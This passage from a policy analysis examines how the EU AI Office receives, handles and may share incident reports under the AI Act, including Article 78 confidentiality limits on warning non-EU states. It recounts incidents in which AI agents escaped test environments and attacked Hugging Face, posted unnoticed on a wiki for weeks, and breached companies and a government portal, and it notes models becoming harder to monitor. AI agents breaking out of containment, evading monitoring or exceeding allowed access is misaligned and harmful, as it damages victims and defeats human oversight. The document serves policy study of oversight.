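That may be roughly what happened in 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the wiki report fell under. The companies informed the Commission about Hugging Face and the Anthropic tests before 2 August, while the Commission could not yet impose fines, so fear of a penalty was probably not their main reason. Both had signed the Code and were about to face questions from everyone else anyway. A less prominent company with a less publicized incident would have weaker reasons to report it.

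Arnold and Llerena think a harm threshold is the wrong test. They criticize US state laws, which also rely mostly on harm, but their argument applies to the EU as well. A government usually needs a report to find out how serious an incident was, so it makes little sense to require proof of seriousness first. They would have companies report anything that is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or exposes a failure of safety or security, which would easily include the wiki.

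One objection is that companies would send in many minor reports. Arnold and Llerena would keep the reports light, let companies combine and anonymise some of them, and ask for a short notice first when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. This seems right for a regulator that also wants to warn others, because a short early notice makes a better warning than a complete account two months later.

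### When the provider does not notice

The disputes over the Act's wording matter only once the provider knows about the incident, because the Code's deadlines start only then. OpenAI was not the first to notice either of its two incidents. OpenAI learned of one only after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. In the other, the agents posted on DseWiki for more than seven weeks without OpenAI's monitoring catching them, and the researchers published their report 64 days after the last activity.

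Other companies have had similar delays. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. When someone else runs the test, the provider may have to rely on the tester to tell it about any incident.

The AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools are poorly suited to cases like these. According to Help Net Security, the complaint tool excludes complaints about model providers' duties, which include incident reporting, and the whistleblower tool is only for insiders. A third channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. None of the three appears to suit Hugging Face, as a victim, or the four researchers who found the wiki messages. They could write to the Office or publish what they know, as both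 did, but a form for victims would let the Office learn of incidents without waiting for a blog post.

Victims have their own reporting duties under other laws. HSF Kramer explains that organisations covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Data protection law also requires personal data breaches to be reported within 72 hours, where feasible. These duties apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

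So if runaway agents break into a European hospital, a national cybersecurity authority could know about the attack within a day, long before the model's provider does. But the authority might not know that a model was responsible, or which one. Even Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, could not identify the model that attacked it. Someone has to connect the victim's report with the provider's, and the Commission told MLex that it was working on the incidents with ENISA. If that cooperation becomes routine, the AI Office could ask providers whether their agents were involved instead of waiting for them to find out.

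### What the Office could have passed on

An intake point can pass on only the information it receives, and in these three cases that information arrived late or at almost the same time as the public announcement. Even if the AI Office had been ready to warn Brazil, it could have done so at most a day before the announcement in the Hugging Face case. In the wiki case it might have had a few weeks or no time at all, depending on the date that Regnier would not give, but the agents had already stopped posting in early July.

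The Office could still have helped foreign cybersecurity authorities after the Hugging Face incident, even though the story was already in the newspapers, by warning them about the affected software once a fix was available. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which other organisations may also use. OpenAI reported the flaw to that company.

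Direct reports from companies would not necessarily be faster. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Fischer and Presta.

The disputed limits of the duty would also affect what the Office can promise other governments. If companies report some incidents only voluntarily, the Office can't assure a partner abroad that no incident has occurred just because none was reported. A company may have decided that its model was still in testing or that the harm was too small, or it may not have noticed the incident yet.

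Shorter reporting deadlines would have done little to reduce the delay in the Hugging Face case. About nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery of its own role, and the Commission knew roughly one day later. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have done far more to give a Brazilian ministry, for example, an earlier warning.

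## What the AI Office does with a report

The AI Office has no deadline for handling a report, and the Commission has not published its internal procedure. Someone in the Office's AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, presumably reads the report first. The regulation and compliance unit would probably get involved if the report suggested that the provider had broken the law.

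### Who else sees the report

The Act does not expressly require the Office to forward a model provider's report to the country where the harm happened. The Office has firmer duties for the AI systems it supervises itself, such as OpenAI's own chatbot. For these systems, it must follow the same cooperation rules as national authorities, including those on notifying incidents to bodies that protect fundamental rights, as the Commission explained to member states in a December 2025 presentation (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). How widely the Office must share a report may therefore depend on whether the fault was in the model or in the chatbot, which can be hard to tell in the first week.

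Member states act together through the AI Board, where each has one representative. The Commission must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't have to show the Board every report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, where members heard a general review of technological developments. Two days earlier, the Office had given the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, a review that explicitly covered incidents. The Board will probably not meet again until early March 2027. Meetings every few months are enough for discussing trends, but a member state that needs a warning within days would have to get it directly from the Office.

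The Scientific Panel's 60 experts don't automatically receive reports. They can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if they need it for their work, and national authorities can ask for the Panel's help through the Office, under rules published on EUR-Lex. The Commission's list of members includes experts from Australia, Canada, China and the United States. Members serve in a personal capacity and have signed declarations of confidentiality, so a Canadian member who read a report could not pass it to the Canadian government.

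### Warnings from the Scientific Panel

Article 90 of the Act lets the Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Panel can do this when it suspects that the model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not yet classified it that way. The Commission can then choose to use its investigative powers after informing the Board.

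Bertuzzi (July 2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. This is unlikely to have worked, because the Commission's press release of 31 July 2026, two days before that year ended, said that the Panel had "recently held its first meeting".

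On 9 October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the members about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any qualified alert since then.

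A qualified alert goes only to the Office. The wording of the provision also makes it a poor fit for a danger outside the EU, although the Panel could point out that an attack method that works in Brazil will usually work in Portugal too.

### From questions to fines

The Commission normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

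If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give that access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation also covers how the Commission opens and closes cases that may end in a fine, and how companies can see the case file and respond to preliminary findings.

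Article 93 contains the powers that would do most to stop further harm. Without fining a provider first, the Commission can ask it to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act, withholds documents, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he thinks they did under the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws.

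None of these steps requires the Commission to warn anyone. A recall would become public, but it comes late in the process. The provider's answers to a request for information are confidential.

### The questions of August to November 2026

The August requests to the leading companies covered outside testing, monitoring of models after release, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reported. They were not about particular incidents. All the companies had answered by early November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

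On Friday 6 November the Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only. DN and Uuk's newsletter, which relays a Commission spokesperson's account, together give these topics:

- how many incidents there had been
- which of them affected Europe, and what kind they were
- which models were responsible
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards
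- reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The timing is uncertain because earlier press reports describe similar requests in October. Euronews, which Constantin summarised on 17 October, reported that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also put the questions about the incidents in October. Either the Commission asked about the incidents twice, or some of these accounts mix up the rounds of questions. Virkkunen herself gave the date of 6 November to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon.

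She explained the second round of questions by saying that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still did not have the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. More than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Office still had to ask how many incidents there had been, so it could not have given Australia a reliable list.

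By 4 December the Commission had publicly used only the first of its powers. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, while a spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It could then pursue the companies without first proving that each intrusion was a serious incident, but it would still have to overcome the Act's research exemption.

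In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked the Commission to use the full range of enforcement steps, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The second request seems more useful for alerting countries at risk, since a fine comes long after they needed to know.

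### How many people work on this

The best staffing figures come from a Commission official, reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In late July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

Other counts differ slightly. In June Virkkunen told the Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. In July The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, probably the same team counted on a different date or by a different method. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement, which is close to the size of the compliance team.

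The number 38 adds to the confusion because it is also given as a count of new staff. Fortune wrote that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people, and Financial Express wrote that it had already added them. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The number matches the Commission's December 2025 presentation, which asked for 53 posts and expected to fill 15 with existing staff, leaving 38 new hires. The posts were for supervising AI systems under the amended Act, so the new staff might never read a report about a model.

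That leaves about 70 people in the two teams most likely to handle a report, and they also evaluate models, answer companies and write guidance. Warning foreign governments would add to their work. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks.

### Cybersecurity and personal data

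Victims file their reports with other authorities, not the AI Office. Under NIS2, a power operator reports to its national cybersecurity authority or response team, which informs ENISA and any other affected member states where appropriate. Organisations report personal data breaches to the national data protection authority. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. A bill the German parliament passed in October would send those reports to the Federal Office for Information Security.

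In its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the proposal that amended the AI Act in July, the Commission proposed a single EU-wide portal for cybersecurity and data incidents. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that the Council would replace the portal with an entry point in each member state. ENISA would maintain an EU-level information point, and further measures would coordinate cross-border notifications. The law is not final, and negotiations can begin only once the Parliament has adopted its position.

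National entry points have an advantage for victims, who would report to people who speak their language and can send help. A single portal would have been better for the AI Office, which could have asked one body whether any company in the EU had reported an unexplained attack like the one a provider had just described. How much the Office loses without one depends on what ENISA's information point contains and whether the Office can search it.

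### Who would hold what in the power-operator example

If the power operator in the earlier example noticed the damage on the morning of 1 March 2027, its first warning would be due a day before the provider's report.

| Authority | What it would know | How it would find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The model, the chain of events and the provider's response | Provider's report, due 3 March |
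| National cybersecurity authority | The attack and the damage, but perhaps not the model | Operator's early warning by 2 March and fuller notification by 4 March |
| Data protection authority | Any personal data that the agent exposed | Operator's notification, normally by 4 March, if there was a data breach |
| National AI authority | Possibly nothing | Provider's report, "as appropriate" |
| ENISA | The attack, and perhaps its technical details | National cybersecurity authority |
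| AI Board and Scientific Panel | Nothing at first | The AI Office, if it tells them |

In some countries, one authority would appear twice in the table. Italy made its National Cybersecurity Agency the supervisor for AI systems in October 2026, so a report sent to Italian authorities "as appropriate" would go to the agency that already had the operator's warning. In other countries, until someone matched the two reports, the cybersecurity authority might be looking for a human attacker, and the AI Office might not know how badly the equipment was damaged.

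None of these authorities would necessarily learn that Brazilian operators were exposed too.

### No duty to look outside the EU

The AI Act appears not to require the Office to check whether an incident endangers a non-member state, or to warn that state if it does. Article 55 covers the provider's duties to the authorities. Articles 88 to 94, which govern the supervision of models, deal with the Commission, the member states, the Panel and the providers. Article 66 lists contributing to cooperation with authorities in non-member states among the AI Board's tasks, but that is too general to require a warning about a particular incident. The Act's confidentiality rules permit some sharing with foreign regulators but do not require it.

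NIS2 has a similar limit, because its duty to inform other affected countries covers only member states. But the directive allows national response teams to exchange information with their counterparts abroad, so in the example the member state's team could lawfully contact Brazil's. The member state's team could describe the attack, but it might have to ask the AI Office which model was involved.

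Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act, so its powers are not designed to fill the gap. A question asked only to identify Brazilian customers would be hard to justify. The Commission could more easily ask where else the provider had seen the same failure, because the answer would help it judge whether the risk to the EU is under control. It can also ask informally, and a provider that wants its customers protected would probably answer.

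In November Virkkunen told the *Financial Times* that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again, according to a summary in Uuk's newsletter. She said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. These efforts may eventually produce an agreement, but they don't give the Office's staff instructions for handling the next report.

### Enforcing and warning

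If the Office did take on the job of warning other countries, it would depend on companies telling it things that it could also use against them. In its most useful early report, a provider might admit that it had misconfigured its test environment, missed the warning signs for weeks and still didn't know which customers were exposed. Those admissions would help a foreign government, but they would also help the Commission build a case against the provider, so a careful lawyer would cut most of them.

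The events of 2026 give this worry some support. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily briefed the Commission in July, according to Financial Express, and an official said then that the Commission might follow up "more formally". By December both companies faced possible formal proceedings. Virkkunen had said that other companies had incidents too, but the November questions went only to these two. Other companies may conclude that openness attracts investigations. The evidence is weak, though, because the two companies' incidents were also the most widely reported, and nobody has shown that a company kept quiet for this reason.

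Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of fault, and the Commission has also made this clear. That should reassure a company that is afraid of reporting at all, but it helps less if the company is afraid of what the report contains, because the Commission can ask about every sentence in it. A provider could therefore send a first report with little detail and wait for questions, but it would risk breaching its duty under Article 55. Signatories have some reassurance under the Act, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

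In the 1970s, American aviation separated collecting safety reports from enforcing the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for a confidential system where pilots report near misses and mistakes, but NASA runs it, partly because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. Under a similar arrangement for AI, companies could send short early notices to ENISA or a separate team in the AI Office, and the Commission would promise not to use a notice as evidence against the company that sent it.

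Removing enforcement altogether would be a mistake. Many pilots report because they want flying to be safer, but a company losing sales to a rival that doesn't report may report mainly to avoid a fine. A protected notice should therefore supplement the Article 55 report, so that a provider that hides an incident still faces a penalty.

Relaying reports abroad would make companies even more cautious. Virkkunen mentioned in Lisbon that several US states were already investigating AI companies. A provider willing to be frank with the AI Office may be less frank if its report could reach a prosecutor in Texas. The Office would therefore have to be able to tell providers which foreign authorities might see their information and what those authorities could do with it.

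## What confidentiality law allows the EU to share

Article 78 of the AI Act would largely determine what the AI Office could include in a warning to Brazil about the agent that destroyed the power operator's equipment. As of December 2026, the Office could probably name the model and tell Brazilian operators which setting to change. To explain how the attack worked, it would normally need the provider's consent or a confidentiality arrangement, in which two authorities agree to protect the secret information they exchange. The Commission does not appear to have made such an arrangement for AI with any country.

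### What Article 78 protects

Article 55(3) applies Article 78's confidentiality rules to everything a provider submits under its reporting duty. Article 78, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces, covers all information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks. It therefore also protects voluntary reports from companies that think the duty doesn't cover their incident, as well as the briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission in July 2026, which Foo reported, and the companies' answers to later questions.

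Article 78 binds the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, such as an outside expert who tests a model. It also binds the AI Office, because under Article 3(47) every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 78, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

Under paragraph 1, these authorities must respect confidentiality in a way that protects five interests in particular:

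- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- information classified under EU or national law

A strict lawyer could conclude that everything in an incident report is secret and that the list gives only the main reasons for secrecy. A more flexible reading is that the authorities may disclose a fact if doing so harms none of the listed interests or similar ones. The flexible reading fits the Commission's conduct better, since its spokesperson publicly confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki.

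Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Source code easily qualifies, but the name of a model on public sale does not. A weakness in a model is harder to classify. Avoiding embarrassment does not count as commercial value, but a description of the weakness may reveal how the safeguards work, which a rival could use. The classification matters less when the weakness is unfixed, because publishing it would endanger public security whether or not it is a trade secret.

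Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the directive, which include exposing wrongdoing in the public interest and protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. The Commission might argue that preventing an attack on a foreign power grid is such an interest. But Article 5 mainly gives defences to people accused of misusing a trade secret, and it would be a weak basis for a regular system of alerts. The exception would also lift only the protection for trade secrets, leaving the protection for the other four interests in place.

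Providers may claim confidentiality for too much information. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that a company needs little evidence to invoke trade secrecy and can use it to delay a regulator. Part of his criticism relies on quoted phrases that do not appear in Article 78. He also treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, but in the Act it limits what authorities may request.

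Gauci's discussion of case law is more useful here. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not refuse to explain a credit assessment simply by invoking trade secrets. A court or supervisory authority had to weigh the interests in each case. The dispute concerned a person's rights under data protection law, so the ruling does not determine what the Commission may tell a foreign government. But it suggests that a provider can't keep a whole report confidential by marking every page "trade secret". Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify such claims, which seems reasonable for an audit but is far too slow for an alert.

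The provider cannot waive the protection of open investigations, because that protection belongs to the authorities. The Commission has some freedom to judge which disclosures would harm its own case. According to Mondaq, it did not publicly identify the recipients of its first formal requests in August 2026, but in November it publicly discussed its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company under investigation by the Office might be able to read the Office's correspondence with a foreign authority. Under Article 75d, a company under investigation over an AI system that the Office supervises can see the Office's file, except for confidential information, internal documents and letters between the Office and the member states' authorities. The article does not mention letters between the Office and authorities outside the EU. The Office could probably withhold these as confidential information,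 but a foreign authority should not assume that the company will never see them.

### Keeping data, and reports from the police

Paragraph 2 lets authorities request only the data they strictly need. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. If the Office obtained a provider's logs to check compliance with the Act, it might have to delete them when the case closed, even if a similar attack in Brazil made them useful a year later. The Office could reasonably treat monitoring the risk as a continuing purpose and keep them longer. Otherwise Brazil would have to ask the provider for the logs.

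It is only partly known how well the Commission protects such material. In May 2026 journalists asked how it would secure access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, which OpenAI had offered to let it examine. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. A foreign regulator will want more detail about these protections before it sends its own incident reports to the Commission.

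Paragraph 3 adds a rule for certain high-risk AI systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities. If a national authority has shared information about such a system in confidence, and disclosing it would endanger public and national security, the Commission must first consult that authority and the body using the system, but it does not need their consent. The rule will seldom affect a model provider's report, which goes straight to the Office. It could matter if an AI agent broke into a border agency's system and the national authority supplied the details.

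### Whether paragraph 4 covers warnings to non-member states

Under Article 78(4), the secrecy rules in the article's first three paragraphs do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". Paragraph 4 creates no new right to warn, but the secrecy rules do not prevent an authority from issuing a warning that another law allows or requires.

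It is unclear whether "cross-border" includes the EU's outer border. There are several reasons to think that it means cooperation between member states:

- When the Act refers to countries outside the EU, it normally calls them "third countries", as paragraph 5 does.
- Article 68 uses "cross-border" for joint market surveillance, which takes place within the EU.
- The European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the confidentiality rules, refers to cooperation "on Union and national level".
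- Paragraph 5 sets strict conditions for sending confidential information to non-member states, and a broad paragraph 4 would let the Commission avoid them.

The last point is the most persuasive. The recital is weaker evidence than it looks. It does not mention non-member states, which paragraph 5 plainly covers, so it can't be a complete guide to the article.

Supporters of a broader reading can point out that the word "including" makes cross-border cooperation only an example in paragraph 4, so the paragraph would cover a warning to Brazil whether or not it counted as cross-border cooperation. They can also argue that paragraph 4 covers warnings and paragraph 5 covers the exchange of confidential files. But paragraph 4 also mentions exchanging information, so the division isn't clean.

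Paragraph 4 is probably best read as preserving any right the Commission has under another law to warn a non-member state, but not as letting it bypass paragraph 5 to share confidential details. No court appears to have ruled on this.

The Commission would then have to identify an existing right to share the information for Article 78 to preserve. The AI Office and the AI Board have a general task of contributing to cooperation with non-member states, but this does not authorise anyone to disclose a company's secrets. National cybersecurity response teams are in a better position, because Article 78 would not take away their right under NIS2 to tell their counterparts in Brazil what they had learned from the victim.

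An international agreement on AI incidents could give the Commission the right it lacks. But Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that discussing global governance with the new US Congress would take time, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

### The conditions in paragraph 5

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 78 that expressly allows confidential information to leave the EU. It sets these conditions:

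1. The Commission or a member state makes the exchange.
2. The exchange is necessary.
3. It complies with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
4. The recipient is a regulatory authority of a non-member state.
5. The Commission or the member state has concluded a confidentiality arrangement, which may be bilateral or multilateral.
6. The arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

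Even if all six conditions are met, the Commission "may" share the information but doesn't have to. The paragraph does not require the provider's consent, although other EU law may give the provider a right to be heard.

The paragraph does not say what the exchange must be necessary for. A natural reading is that the recipient must need the information to deal with a risk. A provider could argue that the exchange must instead help the EU apply the AI Act, so protecting Brazilian power stations would not qualify. That seems too narrow, since EU authorities can usually do their own work without telling Brazil anything. On the first reading, the Commission would still have to ask how much information the recipient needs. If changing a setting removes the danger, Brazilian operators do not need a full root cause analysis.

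Article 78 also does not define "adequate" confidentiality or specify who certifies it. Data protection law has a formal procedure for deciding whether a country protects personal data adequately, but Article 78 has none. At a minimum, the Commission would presumably want to know whether the recipient's staff have a duty of secrecy, whether freedom of information law could force the recipient to publish the report, and whether the recipient could pass it to prosecutors. The Commission would also want limits on passing the report to a third government.

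The wording also doesn't specify whether the arrangement must be with the particular regulator or can be with its government. An agreement between the Commission and the Brazilian government might therefore cover several Brazilian regulators, which would be useful when an incident doesn't fit neatly into one regulator's field.

The Commission may not be able to conclude every arrangement alone. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's attempt to conclude a competition agreement with the United States, because the agreement needed the Council's approval. The Commission could more easily sign a non-binding arrangement, but a provider could then question whether an unenforceable promise guarantees anything. However, paragraph 5 shows that the legislators expected the Commission to conclude such arrangements.

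### Is a safety institute a regulatory authority?

Many governments study advanced AI through institutes that cannot make rules or impose fines. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), it is part of a government department and evaluates models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It would understand an incident report better than most regulators, but it is not obviously a "regulatory authority".

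The wording of the Act supports excluding a specialised institute. Article 66 refers to the "competent authorities" of non-member states, a broader term that could include one. Article 78 refers to "regulatory authorities", and a court might assume that the drafters meant something different. The limit also makes practical sense because regulators usually have legal duties of secrecy and experience with companies' confidential files.

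But the Act does not define "regulatory authority", and few countries have a regulator for advanced AI models. Interpreting the term to exclude every safety institute would often leave the Commission with no suitable recipient. The institute's place in its government also matters. The AI Office acts as a regulator even though it is part of the Commission. Similarly, if the UK institute's parent department signed the arrangement and received the report, the institute's staff could read it as part of the department.

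The safer solution would be for the Commission to make the arrangement with a ministry or agency that has regulatory powers, and to name the institute's experts among the people who may see the information. An arrangement directly with an institute would invite a legal challenge from a provider that didn't want its report to leave the EU.

Any arrangement would have to address what the British institute shares with its own partners. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with its Australian counterpart, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two institutes agreed to share information on the capabilities of advanced models, research findings and testing methods, and the agreement makes staff exchanges possible. The announcement does not mention incident reports, but if the Commission sent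 one to London, the Commission would need to settle whether a visiting Australian researcher could read it.

### International organisations

The argument for sending confidential information to an international organisation under paragraph 5 is much weaker, because the paragraph covers only the regulatory authorities of non-member states. Where the Act includes international organisations, it names them, as in Article 66, which lists them right after the authorities of non-member states. Their absence from Article 78 therefore looks deliberate. The reference to multilateral arrangements doesn't change this, because several countries' regulators can join one arrangement without their host organisation becoming a recipient.

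The open letter in Uuk's newsletter that called for full enforcement also urged the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. If the board were an international organisation, paragraph 5 would not allow the Commission to send it confidential incident reports. Sharing them would require either a provision in the treaty creating the board or an amendment to the Act.

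The EU can still share information that isn't confidential with organisations such as the OECD, including statistics or a summary that reveals nothing about a particular company. The EU treaties require the EU to cooperate with the OECD and the United Nations, but this general duty does not release officials from secrecy.

### No known arrangement for AI

The Commission has not announced a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), and none of its recent agreements on digital matters clearly amounts to one. It may have an unpublished arrangement, but it would be strange to keep that secret, because providers have an interest in knowing who may read their reports.

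Canada is perhaps the closest candidate. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) records a meeting in Montréal on 8 December 2025, which Virkkunen co-chaired with Canada's AI minister. The two sides signed an agreement on AI, according to MLex's *AI, digital identity systems cooperation agreed under EU-Canada partnership* (2025). The summary describes the partnership's aims as competitiveness and digital sovereignty, and does not mention incident reports or confidentiality. The agreement itself may have a clause on sharing information, but a general promise to cooperate on AI would not satisfy paragraph 5.

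The UK may follow. At a summit in November 2026, the EU and the UK agreed to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027. techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* quotes a list of areas the partnership "could cover", which includes AI security and safety. The leaders also mentioned early warning, but for supply disruptions rather than AI incidents. The partnership's structure and function were still unconfirmed when ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* appeared. The negotiators could easily add a confidentiality arrangement, and the next few months would be a good time for the Commission to ask for one.

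The Commission already has an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, which regulates online safety in the UK (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The two plan joint training, expert dialogues and studies on subjects such as the protection of minors and platform transparency. The arrangement doesn't help with AI models, but it shows that the Commission can work directly with a foreign regulator without waiting for a global treaty. Several other EU laws have clauses like paragraph 5, and the Commission has more experience with those.

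### Professional secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their posts. The Staff Regulations, which govern the employment of EU officials, prohibit unauthorised disclosure more generally. An AI Office official therefore can't pass confidential information to a contact at a foreign ministry on her own initiative, even if she thinks the Commission is too slow.

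In a 2006 case about publishing a competition decision against Bank Austria Creditanstalt, an EU court explained that professional secrecy covers information only if a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. In the court's view, a company fined by the Commission did not deserve protection for the details of its offence. By analogy, a provider may have little right to hide that it broke the AI Act. This will help with few alerts, however, since a finding of infringement usually comes long after the incident.

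The provider also has procedural rights. In the AKZO case of 1986, the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor that had complained about the company. The Court of Justice held that before disclosing such documents, the Commission must let the company argue that they contain business secrets, give a reasoned decision, and allow time for a challenge in court. A foreign regulator with a duty of secrecy is a much safer recipient than a competitor, so a court might demand less in that case. If it applied the same rule, a provider that objected could delay the sharing of information for weeks. The Commission could avoid much of this delay by settling in advance which kinds of information it will share and with whom.

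Officials have reason to be cautious about sharing information. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive practices. The company identified him partly from documents the Commission had passed on, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission partly liable for his losses. An alert that includes details from an AI company's employee could similarly expose that person.

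### Personal data and classified information

The AI Act does not change the EU's data protection rules, as Article 2(7) makes clear. For the Commission, the relevant law is Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which covers personal data held by EU institutions. It generally allows the Commission to send such data to a non-member state in these situations:

- The Commission has formally decided that the country protects personal data adequately.
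- Appropriate safeguards are in place, such as a binding agreement between the two authorities, or an administrative arrangement that the European Data Protection Supervisor has authorised.
- An exception applies, for example because the transfer is necessary for important reasons of public interest that EU law recognises.

A favourable decision on a country's data protection does not always cover its government. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, so the Commission would need another basis for sending personal data to a Canadian ministry. A confidentiality arrangement under the AI Act would not be enough by itself, because an authority can keep information confidential without letting people correct or delete their data.

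These rules rarely have to stop an alert, since recipients such as Brazilian power operators don't need to know who was on shift when the equipment failed. Logs are the main problem because they can contain names, internet addresses and whatever users typed into the model.

Incident reports aren't normally classified when they arrive, but parts may become classified if they concern a military site, an intelligence service or a serious weakness in critical infrastructure. The Commission's security rules then allow it to share those parts with a non-member state only under special conditions, usually a security agreement or arrangement with that state. If a member state classified the information, the Commission also needs that member state's consent.

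The EU has security agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and the UK, among others. The Commission could use these as an odd alternative to paragraph 5, for example by classifying the description of a dangerous weakness and sending it to the Australian government. But classification is supposed to protect the interests of the EU and its members, and using it to make up for the lack of an arrangement under paragraph 5 would be hard to defend. Classification would also make the warning less useful, because the Australian government could not freely pass it to the companies that run the power grid.

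### What may leave the EU

In the power-operator example, if the EU had no confidentiality arrangement with Brazil when the first report arrived, the Office could ask the provider for permission to share the chain of events. A provider with Brazilian customers at risk would have good reason to agree. If it refused, the Office could still send a short warning that named the model and recommended a precaution, as long as the warning didn't reveal the weakness or harm an investigation.

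The table assumes that nobody has classified the information.

| Part of the report | What restricts it | Route without a confidentiality arrangement | Route with an arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Little if the model is on sale, but an unreleased model or its link to an incident may be confidential | A warning, or the provider's consent if the name or link is confidential | Paragraph 5 |
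| Weakness | Business secrets, public security and any open investigation | Provider's consent if disclosure is safe, or a national response team using its own information | Paragraph 5, for details the recipient needs |
| Victim | Professional secrecy, security and, for individuals, data protection | Victim's consent, or a warning that gives only the sector | Paragraph 5, plus the data-transfer rules for individuals |
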